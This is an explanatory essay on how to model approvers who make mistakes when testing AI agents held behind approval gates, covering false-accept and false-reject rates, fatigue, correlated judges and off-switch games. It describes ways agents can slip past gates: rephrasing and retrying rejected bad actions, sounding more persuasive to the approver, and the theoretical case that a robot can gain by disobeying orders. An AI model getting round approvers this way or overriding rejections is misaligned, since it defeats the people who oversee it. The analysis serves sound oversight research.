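# Modelling approvers who make mistakes in tests of human-gated AI agents

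## Approval gates and the always-correct approver

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The model outputs a request for an action, a program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. An approval gate is a rule that stops the agent before certain actions until an approver accepts them. The approver may be a person or a second language model.

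Developers add gates because agents make mistakes that are hard to undo. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Deletions made up 39% of the cases of real or demonstrated harm, and where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have independently developed much the same gate, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, a person sees a structured description of it, and the agent resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision.

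How much safety an approval gate adds depends on how often the approver is right. Experimenters often simulate an approver who never errs.

### From proposal to decision

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. A user asks a coding agent to delete leftover experiment output files for a certain range of work tickets. The agent responds with a command that would delete somebody else's files.

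The agent's harness, the program that executes the model's tool calls, holds the command and passes it to the approver. If the approver accepts, the harness runs the command, which deletes the files, and the model receives the output. If the approver rejects, the harness doesn't run the command and notifies the model that it blocked the action. In this case the approver was a language model, and it accepted. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence to the request, limiting the deletion to the user's own artifacts, the approver rejected the same action.

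An agent usually keeps working after a rejection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model in the company's coding agent receives each refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls a person. So one bad idea can produce several proposals, and the approver has to catch each of them.

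The gate also needs a way to choose which actions to hold. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a web-browsing agent, uploading a file always requires approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides whether clicking a button does. The escalation rate is the share of an agent's actions that the gate sends to the approver. A bad action that the gate lets through without approval is the gate's error, and even a perfect approver cannot correct it.

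The default approver is no longer always a person. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code still asked users for approval by default. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that from version 2.1.283 interactive sessions start in auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. A language model in this role is a model approver.

### Comparing a gated agent with an ungated one

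To measure a gate's effect, an experimenter runs the same base model on the same tasks with and without the gate, then compares the harm done and the tasks completed. Since the model is the same, any difference should come from the gate and its approver.

Comparisons of autonomous and gated agents often include more than approval. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran five models fully autonomously and then with a simulated human who answered questions, corrected drafts and authorised actions. On 35 tasks built around authorisation, the simulated human raised the safety rate by 26.9 percentage points on average. The benchmark counted a task as safe if no protected action ran without approval, so a simulated human who approved everything would have earned the agent the same mark as one who read every request. The increase therefore reflects agents asking for approval more often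 and doesn't measure whether anyone would have stopped a bad action.

Zhong and colleagues were stricter. They gave agents routine commands with hidden destructive effects, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked the user for permission to proceed. Because the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files, the researchers recorded this as "asked user" and not as harm prevented, which seems right.

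Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that recruiting users for every evaluation is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. A simulated approver can answer thousands of requests, applying the same policy each time. For repeatability, *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules to decide whether to approve, decline or defer a request. A language model only puts the decision into words, so it cannot approve a request that the rules declined or deferred.

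Simulation is also attractive because a simulated approver can read the answer key that comes with benchmark tasks, but this access causes most of the problems. The simulated user in *Magentic-UI* had a human-written plan for solving each task. With that help, the same model went from completing 30.3% of tasks to 51.9%, although the simulated user supplied the final answer itself in 18% of them. Few real users know the solution before they delegate the work.

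*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the same idea to safety. It compares an ordinary confirmation prompt with a proposed design that shows a trustworthy description of the action. The simulated user of the ordinary prompt approves unless the summary contains an alarming verb, such as "delete" or "transfer", that the task did not mention. The simulated user of the new design sees the true description and denies every elevated-risk action. Much of the difference between the two designs therefore comes from the rules given to the simulated users. The experiment can show what a truthful display makes possible, but not how often a person would use it.

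Standard checks on simulated users may also miss the problem. Zhou and colleagues instructed some of their simulated users to approve broken work, and those users scored higher than the unaltered ones on several existing quality measures.

### What the always-correct approver assumes

An always-correct approver accepts every good action and rejects every bad one. If a gate sends every bad action to such an approver, no bad action runs. This is true for any model and any set of tasks, so it doesn't need to be tested by experiment. If the gate covers only some of the bad actions, the remaining harm measures the gate's coverage and not the effect of approval errors. An always-correct approver also improves the performance results, because it never blocks useful work and the gate only adds the time spent asking.

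For a real approver to behave this way, several things would have to be true at once.

An always-correct approver would need full information. Yang and colleagues examined 143 actions that the benchmark's answer key classed as outside the user's authorisation. In 132 of them, the rule that the action broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool outputs, so a model approver working from those materials could not have known it. The person who wrote the request might know the rule, but would still have to recognise the violation from the approval prompt, which is often opaque. As Zhong and colleagues point out, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the script contains.

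An approver who is always correct would need unlimited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes two hypothetical gates for the same coding agent, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The second looks safer only if the reviewer examines the three-hundredth request as closely as the third.

Even an attentive check can fail. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) present a mathematical model of when an agent should pause for confirmation. In the model, a user's check always reveals whether the work so far is correct. Yet in 5 of the 40 trials in their preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error. In three of these trials, which used a cooking game, participants saw that something had gone wrong but could not find the step that caused it. The other two involved hotel bookings, where the agent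 had sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it was unclear whether that counted as a mistake.

A test with an always-correct approver needs agreed labels for which actions are bad. Turan had three language models, each playing an assigned character, classify 125 coding-agent actions as safe, needing approval or fit only to be blocked. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The most permissive reviewer marked 87 actions as safe and the cautious one marked 45. The score partly reflects how differently Turan instructed the models, so it is weak evidence about how much people disagree. It does show that the "correct" answer can change a lot with tolerance for risk, so an always-correct approver is correct only relative to a particular set of labels.

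Finally, the agent must have no influence on the decision. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what its model approver reads because the agent could persuade the approver to accept, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. An approver who looks up the answer doesn't need this protection, but a person reading a prompt often has little information besides the agent's account.

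### Counting an approver's mistakes

To relax these assumptions, we need a way to describe the approver's errors. In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, the gate sends all of them to an approver, and we later learn which were bad.

| | Approver accepts | Approver rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad actions | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Good actions | 912 | 48 | 960 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

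The base rate, π, is the share of proposed actions that are bad (here 40 of 1,000, or 4%). The false-accept rate, α, is the share of bad actions that the approver accepts (here 10 of 40, or 25%). The catch rate is 1 − α (here 75%). The false-reject rate, β, is the share of good actions that the approver rejects (here 48 of 960, or 5%). An always-correct approver has α = 0 and β = 0.

These quantities often have other names. Yang and colleagues call α the miss rate and β the false-block rate, while Anthropic uses "false-negative rate" and "false-positive rate". Turan's "missed-danger rate" is a different quantity, since it counts dangerous actions that the gate never sent to a reviewer.

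Collapsing the table into a single accuracy figure is a mistake, because when bad actions are rare, accuracy mostly measures how readily the approver accepts actions. The approver above decided 942 actions correctly, or 94.2%. An approver who accepted everything unread would have decided 960 correctly, or 96%, while catching no bad actions.

The unit of counting matters as much as the formula, because error rates can refer to single actions, whole sessions or tasks. Anthropic and Yang et al. report approver errors per action, whereas Wu et al. report a safety rate per task. If an approver wrongly accepts 5% of bad actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad action gets through in a session containing ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same approver could therefore have an error rate of 5% in a study that counts actions and 40% in one that counts sessions.

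The base rate also depends on whether actions or tasks are counted. In the operations tasks of Yang and colleagues, 24 of the 76 actions that Claude Code submitted for checking were out of scope (32%). Those actions came from about 24 of the 128 tasks (19%). A calculation that takes π from one unit and α from the other is meaningless.

### Rubber-stamping, approval fatigue and automation bias

Three terms recur in discussions of why human approvers fail, and writers often run them together.

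Rubber-stamping means accepting requests without examining them, for whatever reason. A user may do it from the first prompt because a deadline is close or because the prompts look pointless.

Approval fatigue is the loss of care in reviewing as requests accumulate, and it tends to end in rubber-stamping. The Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of confirmation prompts.

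Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Even a rested approver on the first request of the day can read the agent's explanation carefully, find it convincing, and accept a bad action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes reviewers who over-trust the system's output from those worn down by repeated requests until they review by reflex.

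The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Fewer prompts should help a tired approver but will do little for one who believes whatever the agent writes. An approval log alone is not enough to tell the two apart. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, and the study warns against reading their repeated approvals as growing trust. A high acceptance rate also does not prove that anything is wrong. If 4% of proposals are bad, a perfect approver accepts 96%.

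A simulation can represent these failures by replacing the always-correct approver with one of four others:

- An approver with fixed error rates accepts a constant share α of bad actions and rejects a constant share β of good ones, whatever came before.
- A tiring approver starts out careful, and α rises with the number of requests already reviewed.
- A deferential approver's errors depend on what the agent writes, so that α is higher when the agent sounds sure of itself.
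- A weaker model judge is an actual language model, less capable than the agent, that reads each request and decides. Its error rates are not set in advance, and the experimenter has to measure them.

The fixed-rate approver is the crudest of these, but it needs only two numbers and lets one calculate the harm that gets past a gate instead of assuming it is zero.

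## The arithmetic of an approver with fixed error rates

An approver with fixed error rates accepts each bad action with probability α and rejects each good action with probability β, regardless of its earlier decisions. Turan's tiring reviewer would not fit this model, but the two rates are enough to work out how much harm a gate prevents, how many good actions it blocks, and when an agent would do better without it.

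### Harm that gets past the gate

An ungated agent carries out every bad action it proposes, so the share of its actions that are bad is simply the base rate, π. If a gate sends every action to the approver, a bad action runs only when the agent proposes it and the approver accepts it. The share of proposals that are bad and run anyway is

πα.

In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, with π = 4% and α = 25%, πα is 1%, so ten bad actions run instead of the forty that the ungated agent would have carried out. If a bad action does harm H on average, the gate reduces expected harm per proposal from πH to παH. This is a reduction of 1 − α, or 75% here, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. A test with an always-correct approver would have shown a 100% reduction.

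Some authors use "false-accept probability" for the product πα rather than for α alone. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026), on robotic inspection, defines it that way and gives the conditional rate separately. A reported figure of 1% could therefore mean that the approver misses 1% of bad actions or, at a base rate of 4%, that the approver misses 25% of them.

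A gate that escalates a share g of the bad actions lets the rest through, so the share of proposals that do harm becomes π[1 − g(1 − α)]. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the main US food-assistance programme, has the same structure. An AI system flags 80% of the detectable errors, and a reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors among the flagged cases, so 64% of detectable errors get fixed. The study then reruns the simulation with different reviewer success rates. With AI-directed review alone, 17 jurisdictions reach the target at a 60% success rate and 21 at 100%. Nobody knows α precisely before an agent goes into use, but trying several values takes little work.

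### When a rejected agent tries again

A rejection stops one proposal, but the agent may submit the same bad action again, perhaps in other words. If the decisions are independent, the chance of k rejections in a row is (1 − α)ᵏ, so the bad action gets through within k tries with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

With α = 0.2, one try succeeds 20% of the time, and at least one of five tries succeeds 67% of the time. A cap on refusals lowers this chance by limiting the number of tries. Anthropic's rule of stopping the agent after three refusals in a row would give an agent that keeps retrying three tries, and at the same α it would still have a 49% chance of getting an approval.

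The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that tries are independent. A model approver that runs without randomness returns the same decision whenever it receives the same request, so 20% of bad actions pass on the first try, the other 80% never pass, and five tries get no more through than one. Most approvers probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Suppose that, for half of the bad actions, an approver has a 40% chance of accepting the action at each try, and that it never accepts the other half. The average α is still 20%, but five tries now get 46% of bad actions through.

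*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), a mathematical analysis of checks and retries, models this kind of dependence by giving each candidate action its own acceptance probability, V. Repeated checks are independent only once the candidate is fixed. A bad action then passes within k tries with probability 1 − E[(1 − V)ᵏ], where E is the average over bad actions. This is at most the probability for fully independent checks with the same average α. An agent that learns from each refusal can exceed that limit because its later requests are more persuasive than its first, so α is no longer constant.

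Many agents respond to a rejection by proposing something different. Suppose each new proposal is bad with probability π, regardless of what happened before. The action that the approver finally accepts is then bad with probability

q = πα / [πα + (1 − π)(1 − β)].

In the earlier example, this is 10 of the 922 accepted actions, or 1.1%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the corresponding result for chains of reasoning steps, where allowing more retries makes the model less likely to run out of attempts but doesn't change how often an accepted step is wrong. Resubmission is therefore dangerous when the agent keeps submitting the same bad action but fairly harmless when it starts afresh, so an experiment has to record which the agent does.

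Even at 1.1% per accepted action, errors add up over a long task. The chance of at least one bad action in n accepted steps is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which for 20 steps is about 20%, compared with 56% for the ungated agent. False rejections make this worse because each one forces the agent to propose another action, which may be bad. If the approver rejected half of all good actions instead of 5%, q would rise to 2.0% with α unchanged.

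A review can also end for good at the first failure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person puts a series of checks to a model that is defending a claim. For each check, the person needs an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes. Each pass multiplies a running score by the inverse of that bound, and the person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. Any failed check ends the review with a rejection. A false claim is then accepted with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. If the bound is 20%, each pass multiplies the score by five, and two passes suffice for δ = 5%. The rejection must be final, because an agent that can open a new review after each failure can raise its chance of acceptance to 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ over k reviews.

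### Good work lost to false rejections

Now take a task that needs n good actions in sequence, and suppose that one false rejection ends it. The task survives only if the approver accepts all n, which happens with probability

(1 − β)ⁿ.

With β = 2% and n = 20, this is 67%, so an approver who is right about 98% of good actions would still stop a third of the tasks from finishing. With 100 actions per task, only 13% would finish.

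Assuming that the first rejection ends the task is harsh, because the agent may recover from a false rejection by finding another acceptable route or explaining the request better. If it recovers with probability r, each step fails with probability β(1 − r), and the task survives with probability [1 − β(1 − r)]ⁿ. With r = 90%, the survival probability rises from 67% to 96%. The harm done by an approver's false rejections therefore depends heavily on how the agent responds to them.

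Recovering from a block takes extra tokens and does not always preserve the agent's performance. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a gate in which a language model predicts the consequences of an action, a rule blocks the action if the prediction is bad, and the agent revises its proposal. With the gate, Gemini-3.7-Flash's completion score on digital office-type tasks stayed at about 88 out of 100, but GLM-5.3-Flash's fell from 85.7 to 77.3. Average token use per task, counting both predictions and revisions, rose to about 6.3 times the ungated level.

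The formula also assumes that false rejections fall at random across steps, but they often don't. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check the work of agents. Some of these programs rejected every test case for their task, correct or not, and they accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. Retrying doesn't help against such a checker, but its false rejections are confined to its own task, so the average β alone doesn't determine how much work a gate will block. If β is 2% because the approver rejects everything in 2% of tasks, 98% of tasks survive, not the 67% that the formula gives.

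### When a gate pays for itself

To put the harm and the costs together, let L be the loss from wrongly rejecting a good action and c the cost of one review. Without a gate, the expected loss per proposed action is πH. With a gate that reviews everything, it is παH + (1 − π)βL + c. The gate pays when the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of its false rejections and reviews:

π(1 − α)H > (1 − π)βL + c.

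The approver from the earlier example has α = 25% and β = 5%. If a bad action does $1,000 of harm, a wrongly rejected good action loses $20 and a review costs $1, then at a base rate of 4% the gate prevents $30 of harm per proposal and costs $1.96, so it is clearly worth having.

The result changes for a more reliable agent. Solving for π gives the break-even base rate,

π* = (βL + c) / [(1 − α)H + βL],

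which is about 0.27% with these numbers, or one bad action in 375. With an always-correct approver the break-even is c/H, or 0.1%. If between 0.1% and 0.27% of an agent's proposals are bad, a simulation with an always-correct approver would therefore recommend a gate that loses money with the real one.

The same bias can enter the design of the gate. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) chooses two confidence thresholds, so that a classifier decides the clear cases and people review the uncertain ones within a budget. It counts false positives and false negatives only among the automatic decisions and treats the human reviewers as correct, so in its model a review never introduces a mistake.

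Rubber-stamping is the simplest failure to model. An approver who accepts everything has α = 1 and β = 0, so the gate blocks no actions but still costs c per action.

The break-even condition compares a gated agent with an ungated one, but a gate can be a large improvement and still leave the agent worse than using no agent. If L is the full value of a good action, the ungated agent in the example is worth 0.96 × $20 − 0.04 × $1,000, or −$20.80 per proposal, so it should not be used. With the gate, it is worth $7.24. At a base rate of 10%, the gate still prevents far more harm than it costs, but the gated agent loses $8.90 per proposal and should not be used either.

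The condition uses the average harm, H, which is correct only if the approver is equally likely to miss small and large harms. Otherwise, the formula should use a value of α that weights each miss by its harm. An approver who catches every misnamed file but overlooks the one deleted database has a low α by count but a high α when misses are weighted this way.

### When a gate raises the base rate

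So far we have treated π as the same with and without the gate, but the gate may change it. A user who knows that someone will check the agent's actions might delegate riskier work or write vaguer instructions. A developer might put less effort into making the agent careful.

Call the base rate π₀ without the gate and π₁ with it. Harm per action goes from π₀H to π₁αH, so the gate increases harm when

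α > π₀/π₁.

If the gate's presence raises the share of proposals that are bad from 2% to 8%, the limit on the approver's miss rate α is 25%. An approver who misses 30% of bad actions would let through 2.4% of all proposals, more than the ungated agent's 2%. If the agent also takes more actions with the gate, each side of the comparison must be multiplied by its own number of actions. An always-correct approver cannot produce this result, because when α = 0 no bad actions get through, however high π₁ is.

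Road-safety research has documented people responding to protection in this way. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) brings that work into AI safety. It cites Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers became more aggressive after seat-belt laws, which offset part of the protection, and Wilde's 1982 theory that people keep to a target level of risk and respond to extra safety by behaving more riskily. In a partial offset, π₁α rises but stays below π₀. With a 25% miss rate, the base rate would have to quadruple for the offset to be complete, which seems a lot for an ordinary user.

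An experiment that gives both configurations the same tasks can detect a change in what the agent proposes, but not in what users delegate, provided the experimenter computes π₀ and π₁ separately and logs proposals before the approver decides. Final outcomes alone are hard to interpret. With Zhao and colleagues' gate, policy adherence rose for all four models in the digital tasks. But in simulated household tasks, the share of runs that confirmably succeeded and stayed safe fell for three of the four, with the largest drop, from 28.3% to 21.2%, for GLM-5.3-Flash. This could be due to more bad proposals or to false rejections that kept the agent from finishing.

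The gate's presence can also improve what the agent proposes. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains persisted, so accurate detection cannot fully explain them. The agents may have reconsidered their proposals. If so, π₁ is below π₀, and πα computed from the ungated base rate overstates the remaining harm.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Setting α and β independently ignores the tradeoff between them. Any approver can reduce α by rejecting more, but this raises β. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, distinguishes between how well an approver tells good from bad (sensitivity) and how readily the approver rejects (threshold).

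The theory supposes that each action gives the approver a certain amount of evidence that something is wrong. For good actions, the evidence follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For bad actions, the curve has the same shape but its centre is at d′, the sensitivity. The approver rejects whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold t. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the two error rates are

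α = Φ(t − d′) and β = Φ(−t).

The table shows how an approver with a sensitivity of 2 performs as the threshold moves. The last column is the expected loss per proposal excluding the review cost, παH + (1 − π)βL, calculated with the dollar figures above and a base rate of 4%.

| Threshold t | False-accept rate α | False-reject rate β | Expected loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2% | 50% | $10.51 |
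| 0.63 | 9% | 26% | $8.49 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | $9.39 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | $20.44 |

The approvers in all four rows are equally good at telling actions apart. An experimenter who saw only the false-accept rates might conclude that the approver with t = 2 was careless or incompetent, although the approvers differ only in policy.

The best threshold depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the general rule. An approver should reject when the evidence is more than a certain number of times likelier to come from a bad action than from a good one. In the notation used for break-even, that number is (1 − π)L/(πH). For two bell curves of equal width the rule becomes

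t* = d′/2 + ln[(1 − π)L/(πH)]/d′,

which gives the threshold of 0.63 in the table. If a bad action did only $100 of harm, the best threshold would be 1.78, and the approver should let 41% of bad actions through. A high miss rate is therefore not always a fault. Over-reliance, on this account, means a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion a threshold too strict for them.

One can also run the calculation backwards, from measured rates to sensitivity:

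d′ = z(1 − α) − z(β),

where z is the inverse of Φ. The approver with α = 25% and β = 5% has a sensitivity of 2.3. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), an automatic checker rejected 83 of 137 invalid results in a set of retail tasks and 16 of 92 correct ones, which works out at about 1.2. Published thresholds need some care, because many authors measure them from the midpoint between the two curves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), on when language models decide to act, defines the criterion this way. On that scale, a threshold of 1 with a sensitivity of 2 is 0, meaning no lean towards either answer.

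If an approver in a small experiment catches all ten bad actions, the measured α is 0 and the formula gives an infinite sensitivity. The usual correction adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of bad actions, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5/11, or about 95%.

For someone designing a simulated approver, the theory mainly helps avoid unrealistically favourable error rates. Halving α while leaving β unchanged assumes a more discerning approver, which needs a justification such as a clearer prompt or more time. The theory also helps distinguish the ways an approver can be influenced. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets out two rival hypotheses about language models that oversee other models' work. A long, rigorous-looking explanation could make errors harder to notice, which lowers d′, or it could give the overseer more to doubt, which moves the threshold towards rejection. Either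 would change the error rates, but only the loss of sensitivity would make the approver worse at telling good from bad.

### Two approvers with the same blind spots

A natural way to reduce α is to require two approvers to accept. If each misses 20% of bad actions and their errors are independent, both miss the same action only 4% of the time. But approvers who read the same prompt and lack the same information tend to miss the same things. If φ is the correlation between their errors on bad actions, and both have the same α, the chance that both accept a bad action is

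α² + φα(1 − α).

If two approvers each miss 20% of bad actions, both miss 4% when their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0). At φ = 1 both miss 20%, so the second approver adds nothing. At φ = 0.39 both miss about 10%, two and a half times as many as at φ = 0. Their false rejections also overlap, so the pair rejects somewhat fewer good actions than two independent approvers would.

The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes,

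k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges the answer is 2.18. On 51 of the 1,000 items all nine were wrong together, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

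These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and labelling sentences is very different from approving shell commands. People also disagree about many of the items, though Kohli attributes only 7% of the gap between actual and independent voting to shared difficulty. I would not use 0.39 as an estimate for an approval gate, but zero is harder to defend.

Average correlation can also understate the value of a second approver. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the effective-votes measure overlooks value concentrated in a small, identifiable set of cases. For example, a checker that examines which files a command will touch might agree with a language model on nearly every command and still catch the one class of deletion that the model misses. If those deletions cause most of the harm, the checker is worth much more as a second approver than its average correlation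 suggests.

### Buying answers from imperfect oracles

The problem of using an unreliable judge predates AI agents. In active learning, a program picks the unlabelled examples it would learn most from having labelled and asks an "oracle", usually a human expert, to label them. The standard theory assumes that the oracle always answers, is never wrong and charges the same for every question. In 2008 Donmez and Carbonell proposed proactive learning, which drops these assumptions and lets the program choose among several flawed oracles as well as among examples.

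Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, restate the problem with four quantities for each pairing of an example and an oracle: the probability that the oracle answers, the probability that an answer is correct, the cost, and the value of the label. Donmez and Carbonell handle the flaws separately. For reluctant oracles, they multiply the label's value by the probability of an answer and divide by the cost. For fallible oracles, they use the probability of a correct answer instead. Where only the cost varies, they subtract it from the value.

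Accounting for reluctance and fallibility separately can favour a nearly useless oracle, as a test case from Wray and Zilberstein shows. One oracle always answers correctly and costs 1. Two others cost 0.01 each. The first answers half the time, but only 1% of its answers are right. The second answers only 1% of the time, and half of its answers are right. With the label's value set to 1, the rule for reluctance gives the first of these a score of 0.5/0.01 = 50, against 1 for the reliable oracle. The rule for fallibility gives 50 to the second. Multiplying the two probabilities lowers both scores to 0.5, below that of the reliable oracle. In the experiments, the older rules did select the bad oracles. A planning method that tracks the likely number of correct labels so far did better on both the income and spam datasets.

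An approver may also fail to answer, for example because they are asleep when the request arrives, so the gate needs a default. If the approver answers with probability a and the gate rejects unanswered requests, the effective error rates become aα and aβ + (1 − a). With a = 90%, α = 25% and β = 5%, these rates are 22.5% and 14.5%. The gate therefore approves slightly less bad work but blocks nearly three times as much good work.

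Proactive learning applies only partly to human approvers. It assumes someone knows each oracle's reliability in advance or can estimate it from similar examples. It uses a single probability of being correct, so it does not distinguish approving a bad action from blocking a good one. A wrong label also makes a classifier only slightly less accurate, whereas a wrongly approved deletion may be permanent.

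### When deferring to an erring human is worthwhile

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a robot that wants what its human wants would choose to let the human stop it. The robot is considering an action but is uncertain of U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once and obtain U, switch itself off and obtain 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

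If the human is rational and knows U, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the robot gets the larger of U and 0. If the robot assigns some probability to both signs, waiting is strictly better, because the human's decision provides information about U at no loss.

Suppose instead that the human decides by chance, allowing the action with probability p regardless of its value. Waiting is worth p times the expected value of U, which is never more than the value of the better alternative, acting or switching off. A veto is useful only if the human is more likely to use it when the action is worse.

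The break-even condition is a special case of this comparison. Let U be L with probability 1 − π and −H with probability π, and suppose the human rejects good actions at rate β and approves harmful ones at rate α. If reviews are free, waiting is worth (1 − π)(1 − β)L − παH, which is the value of the gated agent. The robot compares this with the better of (1 − π)L − πH, the value of the ungated agent, and 0, the value of having no agent.

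For humans who err, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" model. The human allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/τ)), where τ (β in the paper) measures how noisy the decision is. At τ = 0 the human is rational, and as τ grows the decision approaches a coin toss. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

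σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's decision to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess).

So waiting makes sense when the robot is unsure and the human responds to what is at stake, but not when the robot has good reason to be confident and the human overrides it more or less at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

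Noisy rationality is an optimistic assumption because it implies that the human errs less as the stakes rise. Such a human approves 12% of actions with a harm of 2τ but only 0.7% of those with a harm of 5τ. An approver with fixed error rates approves small and large harms equally often. Which model fits an approval gate better depends on whether the prompt reveals the stakes, and the prompt for a command like "python3 setup.py" doesn't.

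The game is also played only once, asking has no cost, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) adds explicit costs for asking and for overseeing, which correspond to c. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each side information that the other lacks, and proves that the robot may then have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human. A rational approver who lacks the relevant facts still makes mistakes, so in gating, α and β reflect ignorance as well as carelessness.

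Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study repeated orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. At each step a noisily rational human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what it infers the human prefers from all the orders so far. They prove that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that blind obedience is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. This is because any one order may be a mistake, but many orders together reveal what the person cares about. The noisier the human, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, although it takes longer to learn the human's preferences.

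The result depends heavily on the robot having the correct model. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that could matter to the human, a robot that was missing some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features did much less damage, because the robot erred towards obedience and still beat blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking how often its own model would have disagreed with a first order. Frequent disagreement is a sign that the model is missing something, and the robot should then go on obeying.

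An approval gate effectively makes an agent obey every rejection, including false ones. By the theorem, an agent that understood its user perfectly could do better by overriding some of them. But both papers assume that the robot shares the human's goals and is wrong only about the details. A coding agent that has misread the scope of a deletion is missing the kind of feature whose absence made disobedience harmful in the simulations, and it has no reliable way of knowing this. Until there is good evidence that an agent's model of its user is sound, making rejections binding seems worth the lost work, provided β is low enough or the agent can recover.

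## Simulated approvers who tire as requests pile up

When a simulated approver tires, each request uses up some attention, so α depends on how many requests came before. A developer who makes the gate send more requests therefore also makes the approver's answers worse, which can't happen when error rates are fixed. Three simulations from 2026 model this fatigue.

### Warming up, then wearing out

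The most detailed curve of accuracy against workload comes from research on learning to defer, in which a system decides whether an AI classifier or a human expert should answer each case. Most such methods treat the expert's accuracy as constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that lets accuracy depend on the load ℓ, the number of cases the expert has already handled in the session.

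The expert starts at accuracy w₀ and improves up to a peak, w_peak, at load ℓ_p:

w(ℓ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(ℓ/ℓ_p)².

After the peak, accuracy slides along an S-shaped curve towards a floor, w_base:

w(ℓ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ℓ − ℓ_m)]).

Here ℓ_m is the load at which the decline is half complete, and k sets how steep it is. One of the paper's example experts has w₀ = 0.9, a peak of 1, a floor of 0.7 and k = 0.1. The peak comes 5% of the way through the session, and the midpoint of the decline comes at 37.5%. In a session of 200 cases, this expert is right 90% of the time at the start and always right at the tenth case. Accuracy is 98% at the 50th case, 85% at the 75th and 72% at the 100th.

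The two pieces of the curve don't quite meet. With parameter values at the edge of the ranges that Zhang and colleagues use for their 100-case sessions (k = 0.05, a peak at 10 cases and a midpoint at 25), accuracy drops by about a third of the distance from peak to floor from one case to the next. The size of this gap is worth checking before reusing the curve.

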